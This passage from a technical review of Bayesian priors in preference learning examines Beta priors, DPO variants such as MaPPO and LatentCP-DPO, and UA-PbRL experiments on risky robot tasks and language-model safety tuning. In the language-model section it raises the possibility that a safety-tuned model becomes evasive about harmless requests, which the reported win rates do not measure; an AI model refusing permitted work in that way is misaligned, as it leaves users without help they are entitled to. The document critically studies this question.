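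A value prior also guards against a different error than a reward prior does. It makes the robot cautious about the loading ramp because the ramp is not in the log. But it does not help if the reward model has overrated a wet-floor run because of one lucky comparison. That run is in the log, so its inflated rewards count as evidence in the value estimate.

An engineer could connect the two by using the reward model's posterior variance as the noise variance in the equation above. Suppose the discount factor is 0, the value has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and the inferred reward is 2. The estimated value falls from 1.98 to 1 as the reward's variance rises from 0.01 to 1. With this change, the policy would give less weight to poorly supported rewards in the logged data, as well as to actions outside it, if the reward model's variance reflects the evidence.

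## Can a prior help when no separate reward model is trained?

Most methods so far fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train a policy on its rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, fits the policy to the comparisons directly. The policy's probabilities define an implicit reward, so a prior on rewards becomes an extra term in the policy's loss.

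### The reward inside a policy

DPO assumes that the policy should earn a high reward while staying close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the policy before fine-tuning. Let x be a prompt or situation and y a response to it. The goal is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − κ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/κ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

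r(x, y) = κ · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + κ · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, point out. What remains, κ times the log ratio, is the implicit reward. Let r_w be its value for the preferred response and r_l for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss for one comparison is then

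log(1 + exp(−[r_w − r_l]))

For example, suppose κ = 1 and the reference policy takes the corridor in half its runs and the wet floor in half. If training changes these shares to 80 and 20 per cent, the implicit rewards are log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. The difference is 1.39, which implies that annotators prefer the corridor 80 per cent of the time.

DPO maximises a likelihood, so it has the same problem as a reward model with a uniform prior over scores. If the corridor won every comparison, even if there were only one, the loss would keep falling until the policy never took the wet floor. The penalty κ determines how far the policy must move to produce a given lead, but it doesn't prevent this because it puts no limit on the lead.

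A Beta prior on the implicit rewards limits it through the same fictitious games as in UA-PbRL. With κ = 1 and Beta(1, 1) on both routes, a single win for the corridor raises its share from 50 to 73 per cent instead of to 100.

In UA-PbRL, however, the average trajectory score is 0, whereas in DPO a response scores 0 if the policy and the reference policy are equally likely to produce it. The average implicit reward over the reference policy's responses is −κ · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the policies differ. In the example it is −0.22. An engineer would therefore need to shift the scores before using α and β from UA-PbRL.

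The environment's transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, so a trajectory's log ratio is a sum over its actions. But the formula for the best policy doesn't hold for whole trajectories when the environment is random, because a robot's policy can't control, for example, how far the wheels slip. The formula holds for single actions if the reward is replaced by the action's advantage, which is the action's value minus the value of the state. If annotators judge segments by regret, a segment's score is the sum of these advantages, and no unknown constant remains.

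### A Beta prior for successive groups of users

Diffusion policies, which are common in robotics, generate an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization* (2024) first trains such a policy on the offline data without preferences, then aligns it with the preferences using DPO. *RoDiF* (2026) also fine-tunes diffusion policies directly, without a reward model, and cites simpler implementation as an advantage.

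The probability that a diffusion policy takes a particular action is hard to compute, so *DPDP* (2026) replaces the log ratio with a difference of denoising errors. An action gets a higher implicit reward if the policy recovers it from noise more accurately than the reference policy does. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the exact DPO loss, and the two have the same minimum only under idealised conditions. A prior on the implicit reward of a diffusion policy therefore applies to an approximate score.

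Miao and colleagues use an informative Beta prior in this setting. Their algorithm, Diff-UAPA, adapts the policy to the preferences of one group of users after another. The groups have different backgrounds, so their preferences can conflict. At each stage, the algorithm maximises a posterior that combines the Beta prior with the likelihood of regret-based preferences.

An objective of this type can have the same form as UA-PbRL's MAP objective, with the current group's comparisons as the data and each segment's implicit score replacing the reward model's score. The optimisation updates only the policy, while α and β stay fixed and summarise the evidence from earlier data about each segment.

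A simple way to carry a prior from group to group with Bayes' rule is to use one group's posterior as the next group's prior. Suppose a corridor run starts with Beta(1, 1) and wins eight of ten comparisons against the average trajectory in the first group. A second group, in more of a hurry, prefers it in only two of ten. Including the one win and one loss from the starting prior, the totals are 11 wins and 11 losses, which give a score of 0 with an approximate variance of 0.18. The second group's comparisons are new, so this avoids the double counting in UA-PbRL.

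The result describes neither group, but its small variance makes it look reliable. An engineer who expects the groups to differ can weaken the prior between them. Halving α and β after the first group would give totals of 6.5 wins and 9.5 losses, and a score of −0.38. The order of the groups would then matter, because the latest one counts most.

Miao and colleagues tested Diff-UAPA on simulated and real-world robot tasks with various preference configurations. They report that it aligned the policies reliably and reduced the influence of inconsistent preferences. Whether reducing that influence is desirable depends on why the groups disagree. If some annotators made mistakes, a prior from the other groups helps correct them. If the groups want different things, no single policy can satisfy everyone, and a latent variable for each person, as in variational preference learning, suits the problem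 better.

### Scaling the penalty on the rejected answer

*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes its prior information from a pretrained reward model for language. It is meant to correct a side effect of DPO, whose loss depends only on the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one. Training can therefore make both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further.

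In one of their examples, two answers both correctly give 12 minutes as the time a printer needs for 200 pages at 17 pages per minute. The reward model scored them 0.95 and 0.91. DPO made the model far less likely to give either answer, lowering the log-probability of the preferred one from −14.3 to −121.5 and that of the rejected one from −43.4 to −443.2.

Let Δ be the gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers, which lies between 0 and 1. Lan and colleagues define the prior as

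p₀ = [exp r_w + exp r_l] / [exp r_w + exp(Δ · r_l)]

The Bradley-Terry likelihood is exp r_w / [exp r_w + exp r_l]. Its denominator cancels the prior's numerator, so the product is

exp r_w / [exp r_w + exp(Δ · r_l)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r_w − Δ · r_l]))

Taking minus the logarithm gives MaPPO's loss:

log(1 + exp(−[r_w − Δ · r_l]))

If Δ = 1, then p₀ = 1 for all rewards, and the loss is the same as DPO's. If Δ = 0, the rejected answer drops out of the loss, and training only makes the preferred answer more likely. In the printer example, Δ = 0.04, so the rejected answer's reward has 4 per cent of the weight it has in DPO. After training with MaPPO, the preferred answer's log-probability was −10.4, slightly higher than at the start.

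A test on held-out pairs shows the same effect. Among pairs with a gap of at most 0.1, both answers became less likely in 76 per cent after DPO and 23 per cent after MaPPO. Among pairs with a gap above 0.5, both became less likely in 6.5 per cent after DPO and 4.4 per cent after MaPPO.

The table shows results on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length. Arena-Hard does the same for technical questions, but compares the answers to those of an older version of GPT-4.

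| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0, MaPPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.24 | 30.56 | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.48 | 28.37 | 22.4 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.71 | 19.35 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.01 | 38.24 | 45.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 46.32 | 51.68 | 81.4 | 87.1 |

The standard errors on AlpacaEval are between 1.0 and 1.7 points, so only the gain for the smallest model could easily be due to chance. Mistral's 12-point gain is the largest on that benchmark for offline training. Direct comparisons between the two methods show smaller differences. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, MaPPO won 53 to 54 per cent of the time across four sizes of Qwen2.5. In a human evaluation with 1,000 prompts and five raters per prompt, it won 59 per cent of the time.

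### Is MaPPO's term a prior?

The gains are real, but they don't show that a prior produced them, because p₀ lacks several properties of a prior. For example, a prior can't depend on the annotators' choices, but p₀ does, since swapping the winning and losing answers gives a different function of the same two rewards.

Lan and colleagues' training data also tie the prior to the labels. They generated eight answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one. The sign of the reward gap between the two answers therefore gives the same information as the label, and MaPPO adds only the size of the gap, which DPO discards.

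If people had chosen the winners, they would sometimes have preferred the answer with the lower score, making Δ negative. With Δ = −0.3, the loss contains r_w + 0.3 · r_l, so training would make the rejected answer more likely too.

Another problem is the size of p₀, which stays between 0 and 1 only if r_l is negative. Lan and colleagues say that their construction keeps it in that range, but with r_w = 0, r_l = 2 and Δ = 0.04, p₀ is 4.03. A probability density may exceed 1, but p₀ grows without limit as r_l rises. Its integral is infinite, and it gives higher density to higher rewards for the answer that lost.

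MaPPO also doesn't keep the estimates finite. The reward r_w has an upper limit because a probability can't exceed 1, but r_l has no lower limit. For any positive gap, the loss therefore keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. In the printer example, with the paper's setting of κ = 0.1, the implicit rewards after MaPPO are 0.4 and −27.8. These rewards imply that an annotator would practically always choose one of two nearly equivalent answers over the other. MaPPO preserved the preferred answer's probability, but the lead is still almost as extreme as it was with DPO.

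Lan and colleagues argue that training converges to a point where log π(y_w) = Δ · log π(y_l) + c, which would control the relation between the two probabilities. They derive this from an equation between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. But that equation holds only at a single point, and a relation between gradients at one point doesn't determine how the values are related there.

In an appendix, they defend their choice of prior on practical grounds, arguing that priors usually come from domain experts, that theirs matches the softmax form of the Bradley-Terry model, and that it leads to a clean loss. They accept that other forms are possible but expect them to make the loss harder to compute. They also argue that changing the reward model can have the same effect as changing the prior. If another prior only replaces Δ with T(s_w) − T(s_l), where s_w and s_l are the reward model's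 scores and T is any function, the result is MaPPO with T applied to every score.

This proof covers only priors that change the coefficient of r_l. A Beta prior isn't one of these because it adds terms for both answers, so trying different reward models can't show how it would perform.

Lan and colleagues tried several reward models, including one near the bottom of a public leaderboard. With that model, adding MaPPO to an iterative version of DPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's AlpacaEval score from 27.8 to 29.8. They conclude that the method is robust to the choice of reward model. But they also used the weak model to choose the training pairs, so the test doesn't show how MaPPO performs with a poor prior and good labels. The gain might also come from penalising rejected answers less in general. A run with the same Δ for every pair would test this.

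If the reward model gives answers 1 and 2 scores of s₁ and s₂, an engineer could turn the score gap into a proper prior by adding n fictitious comparisons between the answers. Answer 1 wins np of them, where p = 1/(1 + exp(−b · [s₁ − s₂])) is the prior probability that it beats answer 2. As with a pretrained reward model for robots, the engineer can choose b and n with held-out comparisons.

With b = 4 and n = 10, the printer example's gap of 0.04 gives 5.4 fictitious wins and 4.6 losses. After one real win, the best lead is 0.33. A gap of 0.8 would give a lead of 3.30. This prior doesn't depend on which answer wins, and it keeps the lead finite and small for near-ties. It makes sense only if the labels come from people or a different model. Otherwise, it counts the reward model's scores twice.

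### Caution without a prior

A method can also limit the implicit rewards without stating any prior. *Uncertainty-Penalized Directed Preference Optimization* adds penalties for uncertain preference pairs to DPO, an idea it takes from offline reinforcement learning. Liu, Xu and colleagues' method, LatentCP-DPO, uses conformal prediction, which measures a model's errors on held-out data and uses them to decide which outcomes to regard as plausible. For pairs, it has four steps:

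1. The program trains an ordinary DPO policy, the pilot, on some of the labelled comparisons.
2. On the remaining comparisons, it records how improbable each actual choice was under the pilot, and sets a threshold that most of them pass.
3. For each new pair without a label, it keeps the outcomes that pass the threshold. It may keep one winner or both.
4. It trains the final policy for the worst case among all the rewards compatible with the outcomes it kept.

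If the program keeps only a win for the first response, compatible rewards must give that win a probability of at least 1 − ε. Let z be the first response's lead under the final policy. For positive z, the worst-case log-likelihood is

−log(1 + exp(−z)) − ε · z

This equals the log-likelihood of 1 − ε wins and ε losses. For ε below one half, it is highest when the lead is z = log[(1 − ε)/ε]. With ε = 0.1, the best lead is 2.20, which corresponds to a 90 per cent chance of winning. If the program keeps both outcomes, the best lead is 0.

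The ε losses limit the lead much as a prior's fictitious losses do, but their effect doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates. Once the pilot is confident enough that only one outcome passes, the target is 2.20, whether that confidence comes from ten similar comparisons or a thousand. With a Beta prior, the lead would keep growing with the number of wins. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the calibration data and error levels stay fixed, their method remains biased in the worst case no matter how many unlabelled pairs it uses.

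The method guarantees that the true lead lies in the compatible range for at least a chosen share of new pairs. The guarantee needs no prior, but it assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that new pairs come from the same source as the calibration pairs.

The measured benefit is small so far. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on rankings of six answers and built sets of plausible rankings from each trained policy. At the same target coverage, their sets were 2.8 per cent smaller than DPO's, and accuracy on pairs was 66.6 per cent, compared with 66.5 for DPO. Their settings imply ε = 2/3, so rewards counted as compatible even if they gave the kept rankings only a third of the probability. In the version for pairs, the same ε would reduce every lead to zero.

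The guarantee also holds only on average over all pairs, so if few pairs involve a wet-floor run, the range could be wrong for all of those pairs and the guarantee would still hold.

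## What has an informative prior changed in experiments?

The clearest evidence for a learned prior comes from two simulated robot tasks, Risky Ant and Risky Swimmer. Xu and colleagues trained UA-PbRL on both tasks with its learned Beta priors, and again with a uniform Beta(1, 1) prior for every trajectory. The learned priors roughly halved the time the robots spent in a hazardous region. The implications for other tasks depend on how the researchers built the datasets and trained the policies.

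### Datasets in which rare means dangerous

Each task has a short route through a region where movement is noisy and a longer route around it. Xu and colleagues trained one kind of policy that tends to take the short route and another that tends to avoid the region. They recorded runs of both, cut them into segments, and used a program to label randomly chosen pairs of segments.

| Task | Runs per policy | Comparisons | Steps per segment | Winner of a comparison |
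|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds | 500 | 5,000 | 8 | Risky segment, with probability 0.6 |
| Mazes | 30 | 2,000 | 100 | Risky segment, with probability 0.6 |
| Ant and Swimmer | 100 | 5,000 | 100 | Higher true reward; if the rewards differ by 10 or less, more steps in the risky region |

The labels lean towards the risky route, so a method that simply follows them will tend to take it.

The varied runs through the noisy region each appear in fewer comparisons. In the first grid world, a tenth of the segments had at most three comparisons, only one in a hundred had more than 94, and one had 1,277. In the mazes and robot tasks, exact repeats are too rare to count, and Xu and colleagues assume the same pattern holds.

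Because scarce comparisons and danger coincide by construction, a method that avoids poorly known runs will avoid the hazard even if it has learned nothing about hazards. (Where rare behaviour is good, the same caution would do harm.)

### From uncertain rewards to a cautious policy

The last stage of UA-PbRL trains a policy on the whole distribution of returns, a return being the total discounted reward from some point onwards. For each state s and action a, a network called a critic outputs 32 quantiles of the return. Let θ_ξ(s, a) be the quantile at level ξ, so that a share ξ of returns falls below it. For each logged step, the program draws a reward r from the reward model and a random quantile of the return from the next state and action. It then adjusts θ_ξ(s, a) using the target

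r + γ · θ_ξ′(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount factor. The spread of the quantiles reflects the reward model's standard deviation σₜ as well as randomness in the environment and in the policy.

The critic comes from CODAC, the method introduced in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021). CODAC adds a penalty that lowers the estimated quantiles for actions the log rarely contains, relative to those for logged actions. Ma et al. prove that, in finite environments, a large enough penalty makes every estimated quantile a lower bound on the true one with high probability. The proof assumes that the log contains every action in each state it covers.

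The policy then maximises CVaR at level 0.1, the average return over the worst 10 per cent of episodes. Suppose the wet-floor route earns 10 in nine runs out of ten and −20 in the tenth, while the corridor always earns 5. The wet floor has the higher average, 7, but its CVaR is −20, so a policy that maximises CVaR takes the corridor. For a random return X, Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, write the measure as

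CVaR(X) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − X, 0)] / 0.1 }

The best threshold b is the 10th percentile of the return, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it.

Whether an episode ends up among the worst depends on the rewards received so far, so UA-PbRL replaces the current threshold q with (q − r)/γ after each reward r, where γ is the discount factor. If the threshold is 6 and the robot receives a reward of 4, the new threshold is 2, ignoring discounting. The policy then chooses the action with the smallest average shortfall below 2.

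This rule comes from Lim and Malik, and later work has questioned it. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) notes that, in general, no fixed policy based on the current state alone maximises CVaR. According to *Beyond CVaR* (2025), Lim and Malik study a special setting where such a policy exists. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that Lim and Malik do not show that their updates converge, and that they take the threshold from an estimated return distribution. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) adds that, in the standard formulation with a running threshold, information about CVaR arrives only at the end of the episode, so the learning signal is sparse. These problems may weaken UA-PbRL's policies, but they affect both the learned-prior and uniform-prior versions.

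CVaR is also more sensitive than the mean to reward-model errors in the worst episodes. Ni and Lai explain that CVaR at level 0.1 is equivalent to an average that gives these episodes up to ten times their usual weight. If the reward model overestimates the returns of the worst tenth of episodes by 1, the estimated mean return is 0.1 too high, but the estimated CVaR is 1 too high. A prior that corrects the scores of rare, bad episodes therefore matters more for a risk-averse policy than for a risk-neutral one.

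### Uncertainty that averages out

Each critic update combines a newly drawn reward with an independently drawn quantile for the rest of the episode, so uncertainty about the reward acts as independent noise at every step. But if the reward model is wrong about the wet floor, it is probably wrong in the same direction throughout the crossing. If the error at each step has standard deviation σ, the total error over n steps has standard deviation σ·√n when the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, and n·σ when every step shares the same error.

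The difference is large enough to change which route a cautious policy should choose in the first grid world. The mean reward per step is about −0.052 on the safe route and about 0 in the risky region, where σₜ is about 0.08. Over 12 steps, the safe route earns −0.62. If the errors are independent, the risky route's total reward has a standard deviation of 0.28 and, assuming a normal distribution, a CVaR of −0.49, so even a cautious policy should prefer it. If one error affects all 12 steps, the standard deviation is 0.96 and the CVaR is −1.68, so a cautious policy should take the safe route.

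Xu and colleagues report that their policy takes the safe route and attribute this choice to reward variance. By this calculation, the variance is too small to explain the choice if the critic learns the values its update rule implies. The penalty on poorly covered actions may help explain it.

### Learned priors against Beta(1, 1)

In Risky Ant, a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal 8.5 units away. A circle of radius 2 in the middle of the direct route adds random noise to the robot's movement. Risky Swimmer has a similar layout for a robot made of three jointed segments. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal plus a small bonus for speed, so the noisy region lowers the reward only through its effect on movement.

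The table shows averages over 100 test episodes and four training runs. Risky steps are the average number of time steps per episode spent inside the region, and worst-case reward is the average reward over the worst ten episodes. The last row is D-PbRL, which combines CODAC's critic with ordinary single-valued rewards and a risk-neutral policy.

| Prior and policy | Ant, risky steps | Ant, mean reward | Ant, worst-case reward | Swimmer, risky steps | Swimmer, mean reward | Swimmer, worst-case reward |
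|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prior, CVaR | 21.8 | −1,896 | −2,215 | 113.6 | −2,913 | −3,498 |
| Beta(1, 1), CVaR | 44.4 | −2,061 | −2,577 | 252.4 | −2,711 | −3,856 |
| Learned prior, risk-neutral | 53.2 | −1,768 | −2,635 | 230.8 | −2,575 | −4,070 |
| Single-valued rewards, risk-neutral | 68.5 | −1,583 | −2,922 | 316.7 | −2,698 | −4,316 |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the learned prior, because everything else is the same. With it, risky steps fell by 51 per cent in Ant and 55 per cent in Swimmer. If the published standard deviations describe the spread between training runs, these differences are about 5 and 12 times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

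The effects on reward are less certain. The worst-case reward improved by about 360 points in both tasks, which is 4.8 standard errors in Ant but only 1.9 in Swimmer. The mean reward rose by 164 in Ant and fell by 202 in Swimmer, though the fall could easily be due to chance.

The robots did not avoid the region by standing still. An Ant that stayed at its starting point for all 400 steps would score about −3,400, far below the average of −2,215 for UA-PbRL's worst episodes. For Swimmer, the two figures are about −5,700 and −3,498.

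In Ant, the learned prior gave a higher mean reward and fewer risky steps than the Beta(1, 1) prior, so it did more than trade reward for safety. But UA-PbRL still had the second-lowest mean reward of the seven methods tested on Ant, above only the Beta(1, 1) version. In Swimmer, UA-PbRL had the lowest mean reward of all, and the learned prior may have mainly made the policy more cautious.

The test also changes two properties of the prior at once. A learned prior can favour some trajectories over others, and it can have many more fictitious games than the two in Beta(1, 1). Xu and colleagues do not report the α and β that their network learned, and they did not try a stronger symmetric prior such as Beta(6, 6). Some of the benefit could therefore come from shrinking all the scores more strongly rather than from information about particular trajectories.

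### How the prior and risk aversion combine

Removing either the learned prior or the CVaR objective at least doubles the number of risky steps in both tasks. The two also seem to reinforce each other. In Ant, D-PbRL takes 68.5 risky steps. Adding only a learned prior reduces this by 15.3, and adding only the CVaR objective reduces it by 24.1. If these effects added up, the full method would take 29.1 risky steps, but it takes 21.8. In Swimmer, the same calculation gives 166.5, but the full method takes 113.6.

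One would expect this if the prior works partly through the spread of the rewards, because a risk-neutral policy depends only on average rewards, while a CVaR policy also depends on their spread. However, D-PbRL is an imperfect baseline because it has no reward distribution. A version with Beta(1, 1), a reward distribution and a risk-neutral policy would complete the comparison, but the paper does not include one.

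Risk aversion can have a large effect without any uncertainty about the reward function. Ma and colleagues created the original Risky Ant, in which the region triggers a large penalty with a small probability, and trained on logged rewards instead of preferences. Changing the objective from expected return to CVaR reduced total violations (time steps inside the region) from 936 to 348, while the mean return fell only from −433 to −456. In UA-PbRL's version, the same change reduced violations by 59 per cent, close to the 63 per cent in the original. Comparisons between UA-PbRL and risk-neutral methods are therefore weak evidence about the prior's effect.

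Xu and colleagues also varied the CVaR level in Ant while keeping the learned prior.

| CVaR level | Risky steps | Mean reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 53.2 | −1,768 | −2,635 |
| 0.2 | 30.1 | −1,993 | −2,539 |
| 0.1 | 21.8 | −1,896 | −2,215 |
| 0.05 | 19.1 | −2,084 | −2,420 |

The number of risky steps drops steadily as the level falls, but the rewards move up and down, which suggests that differences of about 100 points can be noise. They chose 0.1 for their other experiments as a compromise between safety and reward. Choosing it required test episodes in the simulator, which an engineer with only a fixed log could not run. They tested Beta(1, 1) only at this level, so that version might have had as few risky steps at a lower one.

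### Mazes

The three mazes use the same layouts as the grid worlds, but a ball moves through them continuously. Xu and colleagues did not test Beta(1, 1) here, so the closest comparison is ERS-PbRL, which trains five reward networks and a risk-averse policy. PbRL is the ordinary method, with maximum likelihood rewards and a risk-neutral policy.

| Maze | Method | Mean reward | Worst-case reward | Risky steps |
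|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PbRL | 30.8 ± 27.4 | −60.0 ± 0.0 | 272.7 ± 20.2 |
| 1 | ERS-PbRL | 25.0 ± 4.1 | −60.0 ± 0.0 | 172.3 ± 19.7 |
| 1 | UA-PbRL | 32.6 ± 33.5 | −16.6 ± 58.9 | 86.1 ± 86.4 |
| 2 | PbRL | 63.2 ± 5.0 | 42.3 ± 16.7 | 121.2 ± 5.9 |
| 2 | ERS-PbRL | 65.8 ± 5.2 | 48.3 ± 8.0 | 98.0 ± 16.1 |
| 2 | UA-PbRL | 65.4 ± 11.2 | 53.1 ± 10.5 | 5.2 ± 7.3 |
| 3 | PbRL | 64.2 ± 11.9 | 22.7 ± 51.7 | 71.1 ± 71.7 |
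| 3 | ERS-PbRL | 67.7 ± 11.0 | 19.2 ± 68.5 | 53.7 ± 47.0 |
| 3 | UA-PbRL | 70.3 ± 15.4 | 48.9 ± 55.1 | 27.7 ± 33.1 |

UA-PbRL had the fewest risky steps and the best worst-case reward in every maze, but only its reduction in risky steps in the second maze is large compared with the spread. In the first maze, the standard deviation of risky steps is as large as the mean, so some training runs probably learned to avoid the risky region and others did not. The other two methods' worst-case reward of exactly −60 is probably the score of an episode that never reaches the goal.

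Contrastive preference learning, which trains a policy directly from preferences, earned the highest mean reward in the first maze, 47.6. Its policies also spent the most steps per episode in the risky region, 310.

### Labels from people

The only robot experiments with human labels use HalfCheetah and Walker, two simulated running robots from the D4RL benchmark. The labels come from Uni-RLHF, a public collection. Xu and colleagues added random penalties to the evaluation reward. HalfCheetah loses 70 points with probability 0.1 whenever it exceeds a speed limit, and Walker loses 30 points with the same probability whenever it leans too far.

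In the table, violations are steps over the limit, and the worst case is again the average over the worst ten of 100 episodes. "Replay" datasets come from the training history of a half-trained agent, and "expert" datasets mix expert runs with weaker ones.

| Dataset | Mean reward, ERS-PbRL | Mean reward, UA-PbRL | Worst-case reward, ERS-PbRL | Worst-case reward, UA-PbRL | Violations, ERS-PbRL | Violations, UA-PbRL |
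|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, replay | 518 | 679 | 407 | 659 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| Walker, expert | 919 | 1,153 | 601 | 932 | 12.4 | 13.3 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 260 | 384 | 96 | 177 | 44.1 | 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 536 | 551 | 152 | 184 | 62.0 | 49.0 |

The results on the first three datasets are strong. On the HalfCheetah expert data, every method had about the same mean reward, with ordinary PbRL slightly ahead at 553.

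These tasks test caution better than the mazes in one respect. The public labels are for the original tasks, which have no random penalties, so the annotators could not have taken the penalties into account. Xu and colleagues argue that UA-PbRL avoids high speeds and large angles because they are rare in the logs, which makes their rewards uncertain. They don't report how rare these behaviours are or how large σₜ is for them. The explanation would fit the small gain on the HalfCheetah expert data, because expert runs are probably fast, so high speed would not be rare there.

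Returns on these datasets may also be weak evidence about reward quality. Ma and colleagues trained a CVaR policy on the replay data for a risk-sensitive version of Walker, using rewards that included the penalties. The policy had a mean return of 450 and a worst-case return of 261, compared with 679 and 659 for UA-PbRL, which used rewards inferred from preferences. The two evaluations may differ in detail, but if they are comparable, a policy trained without the true reward can outperform one trained with it, as Shin and colleagues found on other offline benchmarks.

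Ma and colleagues also found that their risk-neutral policy often did well in the worst case, probably because mean and worst-case returns are closely related on these datasets. On another Walker dataset, its worst-case return was 1,159, compared with 902 for the CVaR policy. They suggest that CVaR estimates vary more and can make training unstable.

Without a Beta(1, 1) version, the D4RL results don't show how much of UA-PbRL's advantage comes from the prior.

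### Language models

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 human comparisons of answers to prompts. They selected the comparisons so that safe answers outnumbered harmful ones. Here too, then, the dangerous answers were the rarer ones, partly because of this selection. The test used 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm, and GPT-4o judged the answers, ranking safety above quality.

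The table shows how often each fine-tuned model's answer beat the original model's. RLHF is the standard method with a single-valued reward. Distributional preference learning (DPL) also learns a reward distribution and uses a risk-averse policy, but it was designed for disagreements caused by hidden differences between annotators or their objectives.

| Fine-tuning method | Wins with TinyLlama | Wins with Llama-3 |
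|---|---|---|
| UA-PbRL | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| DPL | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| RLHF | 53.2% | 59.3% |

UA-PbRL's lead over DPL corresponds to one prompt out of 280 for TinyLlama and eight for Llama-3. Its lead over RLHF corresponds to 22 prompts for TinyLlama and 18 for Llama-3. If the methods' results were independent, the leads over RLHF would be 1.9 and 1.6 standard errors. Because every model answered the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison could be more precise, but the paper doesn't include one. DPL's results suggest that much of the gain over RLHF is possible without a learned Beta prior.

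The paper describes these win rates as an analysis of the increase in evasive answers, but win rates don't measure how often a model evades. In the paper's one example, a user asks how to falsify documents such as passports. The RLHF version of Llama-3 lists some strategies, while the UA-PbRL version declines and then suggests asking on Quora or Reddit. A judge that puts safety first will favour the second answer. The test prompts all came from harm categories, so the results don't show whether the UA-PbRL model also became evasive about harmless requests, which one might expect if it avoids unfamiliar answers in general.

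### Missing measurements and later work

All these experiments measure the prior's effect through the trained policy's behavior. Xu and colleagues report neither how well the reward model predicts held-out comparisons nor whether true scores fall within the ranges that σₜ implies. They could have checked both in Ant and Swimmer, where they had the true rewards. The policy could take fewer risky steps because σₜ is accurate, but also because σₜ overstates the uncertainty at those steps.

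*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), a later paper on offline learning from human preferences, measured both policy returns and the correlation between inferred and true rewards. It used eight training runs for its policy results and randomly reversed 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the labels to test robustness. But it didn't include UA-PbRL among its baselines, which were two versions of a transformer reward model and a method without an explicit reward model.

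No one seems to have independently replicated UA-PbRL or compared it directly with a newer method. Miao and colleagues reused the idea of an informative Beta prior, but in an algorithm without a reward model. Ni and Lai combined CVaR with preference learning in 2026, but their algorithm collects new comparisons as it learns, and they tested it only against variants of itself. The evidence comparing learned priors with Beta(1, 1) therefore still comes from two simulated tasks with four training runs each.

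## When does an informative prior mislead?

A prior has the most influence where comparisons are scarce, which is also where its errors are hardest to notice. If the comparisons contain no information about a question, the prior alone determines the answer.

### Logs that annotators never compared

Suppose an engineer merges the logs of two robots, one of which has a worn wheel that makes all its runs worse. Annotators compared runs within each log but never between them. The runs therefore form two groups, and the comparisons don't determine the zero point of either one. The model needs one normalising condition per group, as *Semiparametric plug-in estimation, sup-norm risk bounds, marginal optimization, and inference* (2025) notes. A shared prior centred on zero supplies both conditions, even though no one chose them.

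For example, suppose each log contains two runs. The true scores are 2.69 and 1.31 in the good log, and −1.31 and −2.69 in the poor one. In both logs, the better run has won eight of ten comparisons with the other. With a Beta(1, 1) prior on every run, the estimated scores are 0.61 and −0.61 in both logs. The model therefore predicts that annotators would prefer the better run in the poor log to the worse run in the good log 77 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 7 per cent. More comparisons within each log only raise the prediction towards 80 per cent.

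The model also becomes more confident in this error as the logs grow, even though nobody has compared the logs. Every run adds one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against the same imagined opponent, so 100 runs add 200 games that hold the log's average score near zero. The approximate standard deviation of the gap between the logs falls from 1.5 with two runs per log to 0.21 with 100 runs per log and the same spread of scores.

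A few comparisons across the logs then have little effect. Suppose the good log wins all 20 comparisons, and the scores within each log stay equal. The estimated gap rises only to 0.33, which gives the good runs a 58 per cent chance of winning. If the engineer instead puts a single Beta(1, 1) prior on the overall level of each log, the same 20 wins give a gap of 3.3 and a 97 per cent chance.

Learning the prior from the comparisons doesn't solve the problem. Every win within a log is a loss for another run in that log, so each log's wins minus losses also sum to zero. A shared reward function can help, as Fang and colleagues note, if it depends on a feature that varies within the logs. If annotators preferred runs with less slipping in both logs, the model can rank a log full of slipping below one without it. But the worn wheel is the same in every run of its log, so no comparison shows how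 much it matters.

*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends analysing such groups separately. Separate analysis works for a ranking, but a policy trained on both logs has to choose between their behaviours. Connected comparisons can still be weakly linked, and *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) shows that the accuracy of the scores depends on how efficiently information spreads through the comparison graph.

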